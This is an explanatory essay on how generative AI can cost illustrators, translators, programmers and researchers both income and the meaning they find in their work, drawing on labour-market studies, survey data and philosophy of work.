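# Lost Income and Lost Meaning When AI Does Skilled Work

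## What can a professional lose when a machine can do the work?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, computer code and analysis on request, can now do a large part of what illustrators, translators, programmers and researchers do for a living. People with those skills stand to lose income, because clients stop paying for the skill or pay less for it, and the worth they find in using it. These losses can happen separately, since a person can keep a job and hate what it has become, or lose one and happily continue the same activity at home. Public debate often treats both as a single problem called job loss.

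### One illustrator, four outcomes

An illustrator might sell 40 drawings a year at $500 each, for an income of $20,000. She likes solving the problems a picture poses, getting a hand right, and seeing the finished book. Then her clients get access to an image generator that makes something nearly as good for a few cents.

Suppose clients who paid an illustrator $500 for a drawing now offer $25, so 40 drawings would earn her $1,000 instead of $20,000. She stops selling, takes a job in a library, and draws the same kind of pictures in the evenings with the same care. Her skill has lost nearly all its earning power, but drawing still matters to her as much as it did before.

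Suppose instead that a publisher hires her at $20,000 a year to correct machine-generated images. She removes sixth fingers and fixes shadows that fall the wrong way. She still uses her trained eye and earns as much as before, but she no longer composes anything, and her days feel empty.

She could also lose both income and meaning. The price falls to $25, no publisher hires her, and she keeps filling sketchbooks out of habit while wondering why anyone would bother. Or she could lose neither, if her clients specifically want pictures by her and keep ordering 40 a year at $500.

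Economic displacement is a fall in what a person can earn from a skill, whether through lost jobs, fewer commissions or lower prices. An illustrator earns the same $5,000 from 10 drawings at $500 as from 40 at $125, so fewer commissions and lower prices can reduce her income equally. If she makes up the loss with a library job that pays $20,000, she is no poorer than before, but she has still been economically displaced because the money no longer comes from drawing.

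Loss of meaning is a fall in the worth a person finds, or has reason to find, in doing an activity, regardless of what it pays. The illustrator who corrects images all day has lost meaning in her work, even though she may have a happy marriage and a good life. Loss of income and loss of meaning both come in degrees, and the four outcomes use the extremes only to make the losses easy to see.

The table shows where each outcome leaves her, beside kinds of work that people did in those conditions long before AI.

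| | Meaningful | Not meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Clients still pay her $500 a drawing. Elsewhere: teaching, nursing, firefighting | She earns $20,000 correcting machine images. Elsewhere: a job its holder thinks useless |
| Unpaid | She draws in the evenings for herself. Elsewhere: volunteering, playing the cello | She draws from habit and sees no point in it. Elsewhere: drudgery in a prison or at home |

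The unpaid row is easy to overlook because people often say "work" when they mean employment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* counts volunteers, people who care for children or the sick at home, and some prisoners among those who work without pay. The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, adds the amateur cellist and the gardener, who give up ease and put in disciplined effort for the sake of the music or the garden. She also mentions the "alienated housewife", who may know her work is valuable but take no pride in it.

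### How many paid jobs feel useless?

Researchers have measured one cell of the table, paid work that its holder thinks pointless, with some care, largely because of the anthropologist David Graeber. In a 2013 essay, he used anecdotes to claim that huge numbers of people in Europe and North America spend their working lives on tasks they secretly believe are unnecessary. *Socially Useless Jobs*, by the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent (2019), used an international survey that asked workers whether they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society." In the 2015 round, which covered more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries, 8% disagreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and about 75% agreed. The share who disagreed was 6% in 1989, 10% in 1997 and 6% in 2005, so it has not risen steadily.

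Other surveys give different figures, and the wording of the questions probably explains a good part of the difference. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) tested Graeber's theory on European data by counting the people who "rarely" or "never" had "the feeling of doing useful work". They made up about one worker in 20, according to the news report *One in 20 workers are in 'useless' jobs* (2021). Simon Walo, a sociologist at the University of Zurich, used American answers from 2015 to that question and to a more demanding one, about making a positive impact on community and society. Of 1,811 respondents, 19% answered "never" or "rarely". The economist Daniel Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, cites a British figure of almost 40% for people who think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Many competent bookkeepers might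 be unsure how to answer that last question but certain that they do useful work. The most recent large survey, Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, with 36,644 interviews in 35 countries, found that more than 80% of workers in the EU consider their work useful.

People can think their job is useless to society without finding it meaningless, because some do not care whether their work helps society. Dur and van Lent found that about 77% of workers said having a socially useful job was important to them, compared with only half of those who thought their own job useless. Roughly 4% of all workers therefore believe their job is useless and mind that it is. This smaller figure is the better estimate of how many people are in the paid but meaningless cell because their work lacks social usefulness. Their job satisfaction was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than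 that of comparable workers who thought their jobs useful. For people who did not mind, the gap was about half as large. Accounting for wages hardly changed the result, which Dur and van Lent took as a sign that employers do not pay extra to make up for uselessness. These are correlations between a worker's own answers, so a gloomy temperament could explain some of them.

For skilled professionals, the differences between occupations matter more than the average. Almost no firefighters, teachers or health workers called their jobs useless. Nearly 22% did in a group that includes photographers, interior designers and chefs, according to the breakdown published in Money magazine, as did 14% of economists. A photographer can believe that society would manage well without another wedding album and still love working with light and timing. That photographer's job would count as useless in the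 survey but meaningful in the table.

Skilled, well-paid work can also be pointless. Emma Goldberg's New York Times article *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?* describes Brad Wang, a software engineer who spent 15 months at Google on a project that his superiors continued even though they knew it would never launch. Wang compared the work to baking a pie that goes straight into the trash.

### Price, usefulness and worth

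A drawing's price can fall while the drawing stays just as useful. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith distinguished "value in use" from "value in exchange" using the examples of water, which is as useful as anything but buys almost nothing, and diamonds, which have little use but buy a great deal. The usual explanation is that price depends on demand and on scarcity, meaning how hard an output is to get elsewhere. The illustrator's picture of a fox helps a child follow the story just as well after the image generator arrives as before. Its price drops because the publisher can now get a fox picture elsewhere, though the illustrator may well take the lower offer as a judgment of her drawing.

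Philosophers also distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the contrast with the question "why is that good?", repeated until the only answer left is that it just is. If the illustrator's answer is that drawing earns her $20,000, any other $20,000 would serve. If her answer is that drawing absorbs her, some other absorbing pastime might do. But if she thinks drawing well is worth doing in itself, nothing else can fully replace it, and losing it is a different kind of loss.

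Meaning, like income, can come from the instrumental value of work. A nurse's work is a means to the patient's recovery, and many nurses find meaning in that recovery. Because such meaning depends on what the work brings about, it can be vulnerable in a way that the pleasure of a well-drawn line is not.

The definition of loss of meaning includes the worth a person finds "or has reason to find" because of a dispute that Wolf explains through the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity and injected him with something that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would turn a wretched existence into a very good one. Wolf disagrees. Sisyphus now feels fulfilled, but his effort still achieves nothing, and she thinks he must either see something in the stone that is not there or have become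 unable to notice how dull it is. On her account, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a person has to care about something that is worth caring about. Her opponents can reply that nobody is in a position to overrule a contented person about their own life, and she admits that many people feel uneasy about making such judgments.

Wolf was writing about whole lives, but the distinction also applies to a single activity, so the illustrator could lose meaning in two ways. She might become discouraged and feel that drawing is pointless even though all her reasons for doing it remain. Or she might feel as devoted as ever after losing one of those reasons, for example because she drew for a hospital ward that now has all the pictures it could want. Surveys can detect only the discouragement. Someone who thinks meaning is purely a feeling will say the devoted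 illustrator has lost nothing.

Professionals can also lose a job's non-monetary benefits, which are whatever it provides besides pay, such as purpose, company, standing and the use of skill. In the standard textbook model, as Susskind describes it, effort is a cost that workers bear in return for a wage. An illustrator who switches from drawing to correcting for the same pay and hours loses nothing in that model. Susskind doubts that most economists believe this outside their models, and workers' own answers do not fit it well. Eurofound found that the largest shares of EU workers consider a safe working environment and a trusting one the most important aspects of a job. Safety is a non-monetary benefit but not a source of meaning, so non-monetary benefits and meaning only partly overlap. The illustrator who draws in the evenings keeps the drawing but loses the non-monetary benefits of having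 editors, deadlines and the standing of a person who does this for a living.

### Why skilled professionals, and why now?

Professionals here are people who earn a living from a skill that takes years to learn and calls for judgment. This is close to the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, reproduced in the WHO's *SMART Base*, which counts people as professionals if they "apply scientific or artistic concepts and theories", add to knowledge or teach it. The Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Major Group 2 Professionals* lists typical tasks, from research and legal services to making works of art. Illustrators, translators, programmers and researchers are all included, whether they are salaried or sell their work piece by piece.

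Earlier automation mostly reached routine tasks, which people can write down in advance as a set of rules, and economists used to treat non-routine work as fairly safe. Susskind argues that AI has ended this division because machines now draft contracts, compose music and make medical diagnoses. Many newer economic models have therefore replaced the fixed boundary with one that shifts as the technology improves. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index of exposure to the technology, *Generative AI and jobs*, still ranked clerical occupations highest, but it recorded rising exposure for specialized tasks in professional and technical roles. It estimated that one in four workers worldwide had an occupation with some exposure and predicted that most of those jobs would change rather than disappear. AI has advanced since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, as able to analyze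 scientific data, plot the results, build a website and check that its features work, which are tasks that take up much of a researcher's or programmer's working day.

A toll collector replaced by a machine probably loses mainly a wage, though company and routine may go with it. Professionals tend to get both their pay and the use of their best abilities from their job, so a machine that does their work can threaten both. In the Eurofound survey, managers, professionals and technicians all score above other workers on earnings and the use of skill. Professionals are also the largest and fastest-growing occupational group in the EU.

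### Separate, coincident or causal?

Writers disagree about how to treat lost income and lost meaning. The philosopher John Danaher's *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017) separates the fair distribution of automation's gains from personal fulfillment, while Susskind takes seriously the claim that losing jobs would erode meaning as well as income. The question to test is whether economic displacement and loss of meaning are separate, merely coincide, or cause each other.

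If lost income and lost meaning are separate, we can't tell much from a halving of a translator's fees about whether translating still feels worthwhile. If they merely coincide, the machine causes both directly, by lowering the price of the work and taking over the absorbing part of the job, and neither loss causes the other.

Losing income could lead to a loss of meaning, most simply by leaving less time for meaningful work. Suppose each of the illustrator's drawings takes 25 hours, so that she spends 1,000 hours a year on 40 of them. If she instead drew after work for two hours on 250 evenings, she would have 500 hours, enough for 20. She could keep drawing as much as before only if she had more hours to spare. Meaningful work can also depend on income from other jobs. Kelly Eden, a writer whom Goldberg interviewed, used such income to support the magazine writing she cared about. In one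 of those jobs, she drafted emails for a chocolate company's owner, who paid her 50 cents a word until he switched to ChatGPT.

A loss of meaning could also cause a loss of income, if people who no longer see the point of their work stop improving at it or leave. In Dur and van Lent's survey, workers who cared about having a useful job but thought theirs wasn't were more likely to expect to look for another employer within a year, which is slight evidence for this.

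Suppose the illustrator has lost both the $20,000 in income and her sense that drawing is worthwhile. Giving her back the money would show what caused the second loss. If being short of money and time had spoiled drawing for her, she should come to find it worthwhile again. If the machine had spoiled it directly, she will still not draw even with the money.

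## Why do skilled people lose income to AI, and how much have they lost so far?

Clients who used to pay the illustrator $500 for a drawing now offer $25, although her drawings are as useful as ever. They can offer so little because AI gives them a cheap substitute.

### The $500 drawing and the $5 image

Suppose a publisher would pay up to $800 for a picture of a fox. An illustrator charges $500, the usual price for work of her standard, so the publisher comes out $300 ahead. The drawing takes her 25 hours. Her next best job, at the library, pays $16 an hour, so she would earn $400 there in the same time, and drawing leaves her $100 ahead. Any price between $400 and $800 would benefit both of them. The actual price depends on how many other people can draw such a fox and how many publishers want one.

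Now the publisher gets access to an image generator. Each image costs a few cents to generate, but an employee has to write the request and throw out the failures, so a usable one costs $5 in all. The publisher thinks it's slightly worse than the illustrator's and values it at $780. Using it leaves the publisher $775 ahead, and the illustrator can match that only by charging $25 or less.

The most she can charge now is the cost of the substitute ($5) plus the extra value the buyer sees in her version ($20). The fox's $800 value to the buyer no longer affects that limit. If the fox were going on the cover of a bestseller and were worth $8,000, she could still charge only $25, as long as the machine's version was worth just $20 less. Copyright, reputation and other protections help her charge more by making the substitute harder to use or increasing the difference in value.

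The illustrator would earn $1 an hour on a $25 commission that takes her 25 hours, so she works at the library instead. A statistician would record a lost commission, although she turned it down because the price had fallen. A faster illustrator with no other job might accept the $25, and the same statistics would record a drop in pay.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher: value of the picture minus its cost | $300 | $775 | +$475 |
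| Illustrator: pay minus what the library would pay | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Both together | $400 | $775 | +$375 |

The $495 difference between the two prices goes first to the publisher, who is $475 better off after subtracting $20 for the lower quality. If rival publishers use the same software, competition should lead them to pass much of the saving on to readers. A book with 20 pictures costs $9,900 less to illustrate, or about $2 a copy on a print run of 5,000. An AI company with no competitors could take most of the saving by raising the cost of a machine image to nearly $480 before the publisher went back to the illustrator, but it can't raise the cost that far when several similar generators are on sale.

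The illustrator loses $500 of drawing income, but how much worse off she is depends on what other work she can find. If the library hires her, she is only $100 worse off; otherwise she is out the full $500 and has 25 empty hours. Economists call the $100 a rent, the part of a worker's pay above what they could earn in their next best job.

An image generator might instead be useful only to trained illustrators. Suppose it lets them finish a picture of a fox in 5 hours instead of 25. The first to use it collect $500 for 5 hours' work. Once the others catch up, they undercut one another until the price approaches $80, which is what 5 hours of work at the library pays. To earn $20,000 at that price, she would need 250 commissions a year instead of 40. Whether buyers want over six times as many pictures depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how much more people buy when a price falls.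 Companies with long lists of software they could never afford might well order that much more code, but publishers probably don't need that many more illustrations.

Many freelancers on online platforms use the same AI tools that their clients can use instead of hiring them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) proposes the term "adoption bind" for this situation, which 30 Bangladeshi freelancers described in interviews.

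New skills also provide evidence that scarcity sets pay. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes research by the economist David Autor and three colleagues on American workers in new kinds of jobs. These workers earn more than similar workers in established occupations, but the premium shrinks as more people learn the skill, even if the work is still just as useful.

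### Simple tasks and expert tasks

An image generator that replaces a whole commission is an extreme case, because most jobs combine many tasks and software takes over only some of them. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. If software removes a job's simpler tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and competition among them lowers pay.

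Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose work looked equally easy to computerize 40 years ago. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% while employment grew by 175%.

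Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of job descriptions, treating rare, specialized words as a sign of expert work. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, wages rose by 18%. Apart from changes in expertise, losing tasks tends to reduce both employment and pay, because employers need less work done.

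Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers to gain when AI writes routine code, since they can spend more time on design. But writing working code is the expert part of a junior engineer's job, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level wages to fall. They think employment might grow as people with weaker technical skills enter the field.

The same argument applies to translation. A patent translator who no longer has to look up terms or format pages can concentrate on the passages that few people could translate, and should be able to charge more. A translator of hotel websites whose clients already have a machine draft only has to check it, which clients may think any bilingual person can do. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how this checking, called post-editing, sells for less than translation from scratch. But finding a mistake in a fluent sentence can take more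 care than writing a correct one. If clients overestimate how many people could do the job well, a translator's pay can fall more than the skill required does.

An illustrator would gain from software that filled in flat colors while she drew the figures. But if the software draws the figures and her job is to correct them, she competes with everyone who can spot a hand with the wrong number of fingers. The publisher who pays her $20,000 a year to correct machine images would probably soon find someone willing to do it for less.

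People in the same job can also fare differently because they are good at different parts of it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modeled this using American work histories and 38 task categories. In their simulation of office jobs, people who excel at processing information move to other occupations and lose pay, while colleagues who are better with customers stay and earn more. The simulation shows how such a split could arise, but it doesn't measure how many people have experienced it.

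### Why employers automate well-paid tasks

Employers also have a reason to start by automating tasks that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a union agreement gives an insurance company's translator $27 an hour, and her next best job would pay $20. Software that does the same hour of work costs $24. The company saves $3 an hour by replacing her, but it would have kept her if she had earned $20. Society loses $4 an hour because it spends $24 on software to free labor worth $20 elsewhere.

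Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that this logic leads firms to automate tasks that pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that automation displaced workers from jobs paying about 35% more than their next best option. The loss of these rents accounts for one-fifth of the drop in pay of the groups most exposed to automation, relative to other workers. They also estimate that the waste from automating high-rent tasks canceled 60% to 90% of automation's productivity gains.

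Acemoglu and Restrepo define a rent more narrowly than usual. They include pay that is high because of bargaining, licensing rules or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated, but not pay that is high because a skill is scarce. They would count the illustrator's extra $100 as a rent if she earns it because publishers stick to an agreed minimum fee, but not if she earns it because few people draw as well. Their data end before generative AI, so they give a reason to expect employers to automate the work of well-protected professionals, but don't show that this has happened.

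### What have freelancers lost?

Freelancers renegotiate their price with every job, so a new substitute for their work should affect them early. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used each worker's profile and posted hourly rate to predict how many contracts that worker would win, and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. Then they compared job categories more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

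Education, experience, client reviews and other signs of skill became less important in categories exposed to AI. Their contribution fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed categories compared with a category that had no exposure, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. Workers with strong profiles lost more of their advantage, and clients moved toward cheaper workers. These shifts were modest but were largest at the end of the period. They are what one would expect if clients thought a good freelancer's work was now worth only a little more than anyone else's.

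Siddiq and Zhang measured hiring, so their percentages are not losses of income. They also saw profiles and rates only as of March 2026, so their data leave out people who had closed their accounts by then. If those people had lost the most work, the true effect on freelancers is larger than the study's estimate.

The best-known estimates of freelancers' earnings are now dated because they cover the first AI tools. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* recounts a 2024 study in which Xiang Hui and colleagues reported that freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after these tools appeared in 2022. This implies that earnings per contract fell by about 3%. Experienced freelancers did especially badly, which fits the later Upwork finding that a strong profile now matters less.

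Ozge Demirci and colleagues counted 1.4 million job advertisements from July 2021 to July 2023, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to those for work that is harder to automate. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Neither figure measures lost income, because an advertisement is only a chance to earn and some clients may have moved their hiring elsewhere.

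*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes a study by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand for freelance writing and translation had fallen, most sharply for short jobs. In work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* also lists translation among the hardest-hit work, along with simple graphic design, and mentions research that found earnings losses of up to 14% among freelancers highly exposed to AI. It also cites Upwork's report that contracts worth more than $1,000 have increased, though Upwork has an interest in reporting this.

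Freelancers interviewed by Rajpal and colleagues said that clients now generate routine work themselves with AI, then hire a person to fix it for less than they once paid for an original. Contract records lack this detail. The interviews are direct evidence of what clients offered these freelancers, but they don't show how common such offers are.

Surveys that ask authors or artists whether AI has reduced their income also rely on guesswork. A novelist can see from her accounts that she earned $3,000 less this year. But to say that AI caused the drop, she has to guess what she would have earned without it, and she never learns why potential clients didn't contact her. People who have lost work may also be more likely to respond. These surveys are good evidence of what people in a profession believe is happening to them, but weaker evidence of how much income they have lost to AI.

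### What have employees lost?

Among employees, the clearest losses are to people starting out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, up to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Young people in the most exposed occupations had 19% fewer jobs than if employment there had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

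Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay changed at about the same rate in exposed occupations as in others. A 23-year-old who trained as a programmer and never gets a first job has lost earning power from that skill, but pay data don't record the loss. The data also exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the highest-paid exposed jobs.

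Autor and Thompson expected nearly the opposite for junior programmers, with lower pay and perhaps more jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust. If a company won't offer graduates less than the usual starting salary, it can respond to a cheap substitute only by not hiring them, much as the illustrator declined to draw for $25.

It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts one version of the estimate from 18% to 9%. That comparison might remove the effect of something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it might also remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what people learn from books. A national survey also shows a much smaller gap, about 2 percentage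 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Other evidence suggests that AI contributed, because the decline is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, and it continued long after interest rates had peaked.

In Norway, private-sector employment barely changed between October 2022 and February 2026, growing by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed, according to *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026). The paper found some decline among young software developers, but no clear decline among young people across all highly exposed jobs. It also cites a Swedish study that found a 5.5% fall in employment among exposed 22- to 25-year-olds by early 2025, and a Finnish study that found no effect.

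The most detailed evidence on employees' earnings comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who did not use them, but this gap existed before ChatGPT. After adjusting for it, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the average effect on earnings two years after ChatGPT's release was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction.

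Their study also found that even workers who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day saw no change in their earnings relative to other people's. These workers may have overestimated the time they saved, or their employers may have kept the benefit. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

### How can small and large effects both be right?

The Danish and Norwegian records cover only employees, and the American payroll data cover only full-time employees, so self-employed illustrators and literary translators appear in none of them. In an occupation with 950 employees earning $50,000 each and 50 freelancers earning $20,000 each, total earnings would fall by only about 1% if the freelancers lost half their income. Researchers would have trouble detecting that drop even if they studied everyone in the occupation, and they would correctly find no loss if they studied only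 employees.

The young Americans are also a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and somewhat over half of them worked in the most exposed occupations, so a 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs is only about 1% of all employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore find a large gap for this group but no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample had risen by about 6% since November 2022.

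Studies also differ in whom they compare. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who use chatbots with people who don't, and workplaces that encourage their use with workplaces that don't. But an illustrator who refuses to use AI can still lose her clients to it. If AI lowers the price of work equally for users and non-users, comparing the two groups will not reveal the loss. Humlum and Vestergaard offer evidence against a large hidden loss of this kind. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of Danish earnings, and almost no non-users said that AI had affected their pay. This is fairly convincing evidence for Danish employees up to December 2024, when the data end, but weak evidence about freelancers or the effects of the more capable systems released since.

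In Denmark, employment has also fallen among young people in exposed occupations, but no faster in workplaces that encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers' adoption of chatbots did not drive the fall. The same issue complicates this finding, because AI could still have contributed if companies stopped hiring because of what they expected it to do, or if their customers were using it. For example, a translation agency that bans chatbots still loses orders when a hotel uses one to translate its own website.

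Large percentages can also exaggerate a loss, because many describe a gap between two groups. About half of the gap among young Americans comes from growth in jobs less exposed to AI, and half from decline in exposed ones. And a programmer who loses a contract on Upwork may find one elsewhere or take a better-paid job. In Denmark, the earnings of chatbot users who changed occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. However, these users were too few to raise the average, and they might have done well anyway.

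## What makes work meaningful, and which parts depend on being paid?

When the illustrator stops selling drawings, she loses her fees. She also loses any other benefits of drawing that depended on having a buyer.

Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four main benefits of a job apart from pay: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They argue that these are separable, describing people who have one without the others. They leave open which of these a job needs to be meaningful, and other philosophers disagree about which matters most. John Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, suggests that the core good is achievement. *Good Work* puts contribution first, arguing that most people want fulfillment from work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others.

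### Which of these goods need a buyer?

Gheaus and Herzog define excellence to include both developing a skill and making something good with it. It concerns a worker's relation to what she does, so nobody else has to want the result. Their example is the young Karl Marx, who struggled with difficult ideas while he was lonely, lacked recognition and had no idea whether his work would be useful. Similarly, an illustrator who learns to draw a horse's hind legs correctly has improved just as much even if nobody else sees the drawing.

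But excellence takes time, and most people have to spend much of theirs earning a living. Gheaus and Herzog argue that people with a job and a family to look after can rarely become excellent at something else in the hours left over, so they need a job they can become excellent at. Clients also provide criticism. An illustrator learns something when an editor sends back her drawing because the fox looks like a dog. If she draws only for herself, she has to find that criticism elsewhere.

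Achievement, in Tasioulas's sense, takes more than skill. It means using one's abilities to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end, and it is more valuable the harder the challenge and the worthier the end. A drawing of a fox that helps a child follow a story may therefore be a greater achievement than an equally good one left in a drawer. This gives the illustrator a reason to want readers, but a child who borrows the book from a library adds as much to the achievement as one whose parents bought it.

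To contribute, people must also do work that is useful to someone, but that person doesn't have to pay for it. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not anyone pays for it. Raising a child is work on this definition because society depends on it, but taking a depressed friend out for a round of golf is not, however much it helps the friend. People can also be paid without contributing. Gheaus and Herzog mention people in finance before the 2008 crash, some of whose work may have been useless or destructive.

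Still, being paid makes it easier for people to contribute and to know that they have. People rarely pay for things they expect to be useless, so a publisher who pays $500 for a picture gives the illustrator good evidence that someone wants it. If she posts it online for free, she may never find out whether anyone does. Employers also own the equipment and employ the colleagues that many contributions require. A medical researcher who loses her job can still read and think, but she can't run a clinical trial on her own. Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, recounts an argument by the business scholars Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf that paid jobs are "platforms" that most people need in order to have much influence on society.

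Community means doing things together on fairly free and equal terms. Low-paid workers making cheap ornaments can have plenty of it, amateur choirs have it without pay, and well-paid executives in a rigid hierarchy may have none. Employment mostly helps by bringing the same people together every week, but it can also harm community, because employees who badly need their jobs find it hard to deal with their bosses as equals. A freelance illustrator who works alone at home may have had little community to lose.

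Recognition is harder to separate from pay. It depends on what other people think, and Gheaus and Herzog note that people can respect someone for earning a high salary.

### Chess, candy and the life of a painter

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses an example to explain why some rewards of an activity don't depend on pay. He imagines teaching chess to a clever child who loves candy but has no interest in the game. He offers the child candy for playing with him, and more for winning. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. But the child may come to enjoy working out a position and trying to excel at the game. A child who cheats then "will be defeating not me, but himself or herself", because winning by cheating brings candy without the insight that comes from playing well.

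MacIntyre calls the candy an external good. For adults, the external goods of chess are money, status and prestige, which people can always get in some other way. Internal goods are rewards people can get only by taking part in a practice, his word for a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards. *Missing the point?* (2026) gives tactical awareness and a particular kind of strategic imagination as examples from chess. Suppose the child grows up to earn $60,000 a year from tournaments, and then the sponsors leave. The player loses that income but can still get the same internal goods from every game against a strong opponent.

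But in portrait painting, another of MacIntyre's examples, the internal goods include both excellent portraits and "the good of a certain kind of life", the life of a painter. Someone with a bank job might still paint an excellent portrait on Sundays. If part of the good is organizing one's days around looking and painting, though, working at the bank five days a week takes much of it away. The painter therefore needs an income but not necessarily buyers, since an inheritance would protect that life as well as commissions would.

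Practices also need money to survive. The political theorist Keith Breen points out, in a passage collected in On Work's *Theme*, that MacIntyre accepts that external goods "genuinely are goods" and that all practices require them to endure. Art schools, for example, rely on students who hope to earn something from what they learn. If nobody could earn money from illustration, a gifted amateur might notice no difference this year, but in 30 years she might have trouble finding a teacher, or anyone who could tell her why a drawing doesn't work. The internal goods of illustration could therefore become harder to reach, even for people who never cared about selling their work.

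### Forty students and their Lego figures

Meaning can also change while pay stays the same. In an experiment in *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), 40 male Harvard students assembled Lego figures called Bionicles, each with 40 pieces. The first figure took about 10 minutes and earned $2.00, and the pay fell by 11 cents with each further figure until it reached 2 cents. The students' only decision was when to stop.

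Ariely and colleagues paid students to build figures. Half the students' finished figures piled up on the desk. In what the researchers called the Sisyphus condition, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. Both groups had the same instructions and rates of pay, and both could see how many figures they had completed.

| | Figures kept | Figures taken apart |
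|---|---|---|
| Average number built | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings | $14.40 | $11.52 |
| Pay for a figure at which the median student stopped | $1.01 | $1.40 |

Students who watched the figures they had built being taken apart stopped working at a rate of pay about 40% higher than other students did, a difference of 39 cents a figure. Economists call the extra pay that people demand for unpleasant or pointless work a compensating wage difference. People may not get the extra pay they demand, however. Dur and van Lent's survey gave little evidence that employers pay more for jobs that workers consider useless.

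Skill also mattered less when the figures were taken apart. Among students who kept their figures, those who built the first one quickly went on to build more. That link was absent in the Sisyphus group. Ariely and colleagues suggest that these students became too disenchanted to weigh their time against the money. If professionals respond the same way, pointless work might waste the most talent among the most skilled people.

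The experiment is good evidence that people can lose some of their reason to work even when the pay on offer stays the same. It measures how long students would work at a given rate of pay, which is only an indirect sign of how meaningful they found the task. The students also hadn't spent years learning to build Lego figures, as many skilled workers have spent learning their trades. Because both groups were paid, the results can't show whether a meaningful activity stays meaningful when the pay stops.

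### Danaher's case for life without paid work

John Danaher thinks that people could find more meaning without paid work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) defines work as using skills and performing activities for an actual or hoped-for economic reward. The illustrator is working when she draws a fox for a publisher, but not when she draws the same fox for her niece. Danaher thinks the lost income would be easy to replace in theory, though hard in practice. One option is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He finds the loss of purpose more challenging.

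In an essay for IEET, a technology ethics institute, he argues that people already find the goods on Gheaus and Herzog's list (excellence, contribution, community and status) in unpaid activities such as sports and hobbies. He thinks jobs seem special only because people have to spend so much of their lives in them to survive. Gheaus and Herzog largely agree. They write that a basic income, or much shorter working hours, would make it less important how jobs distribute these goods.

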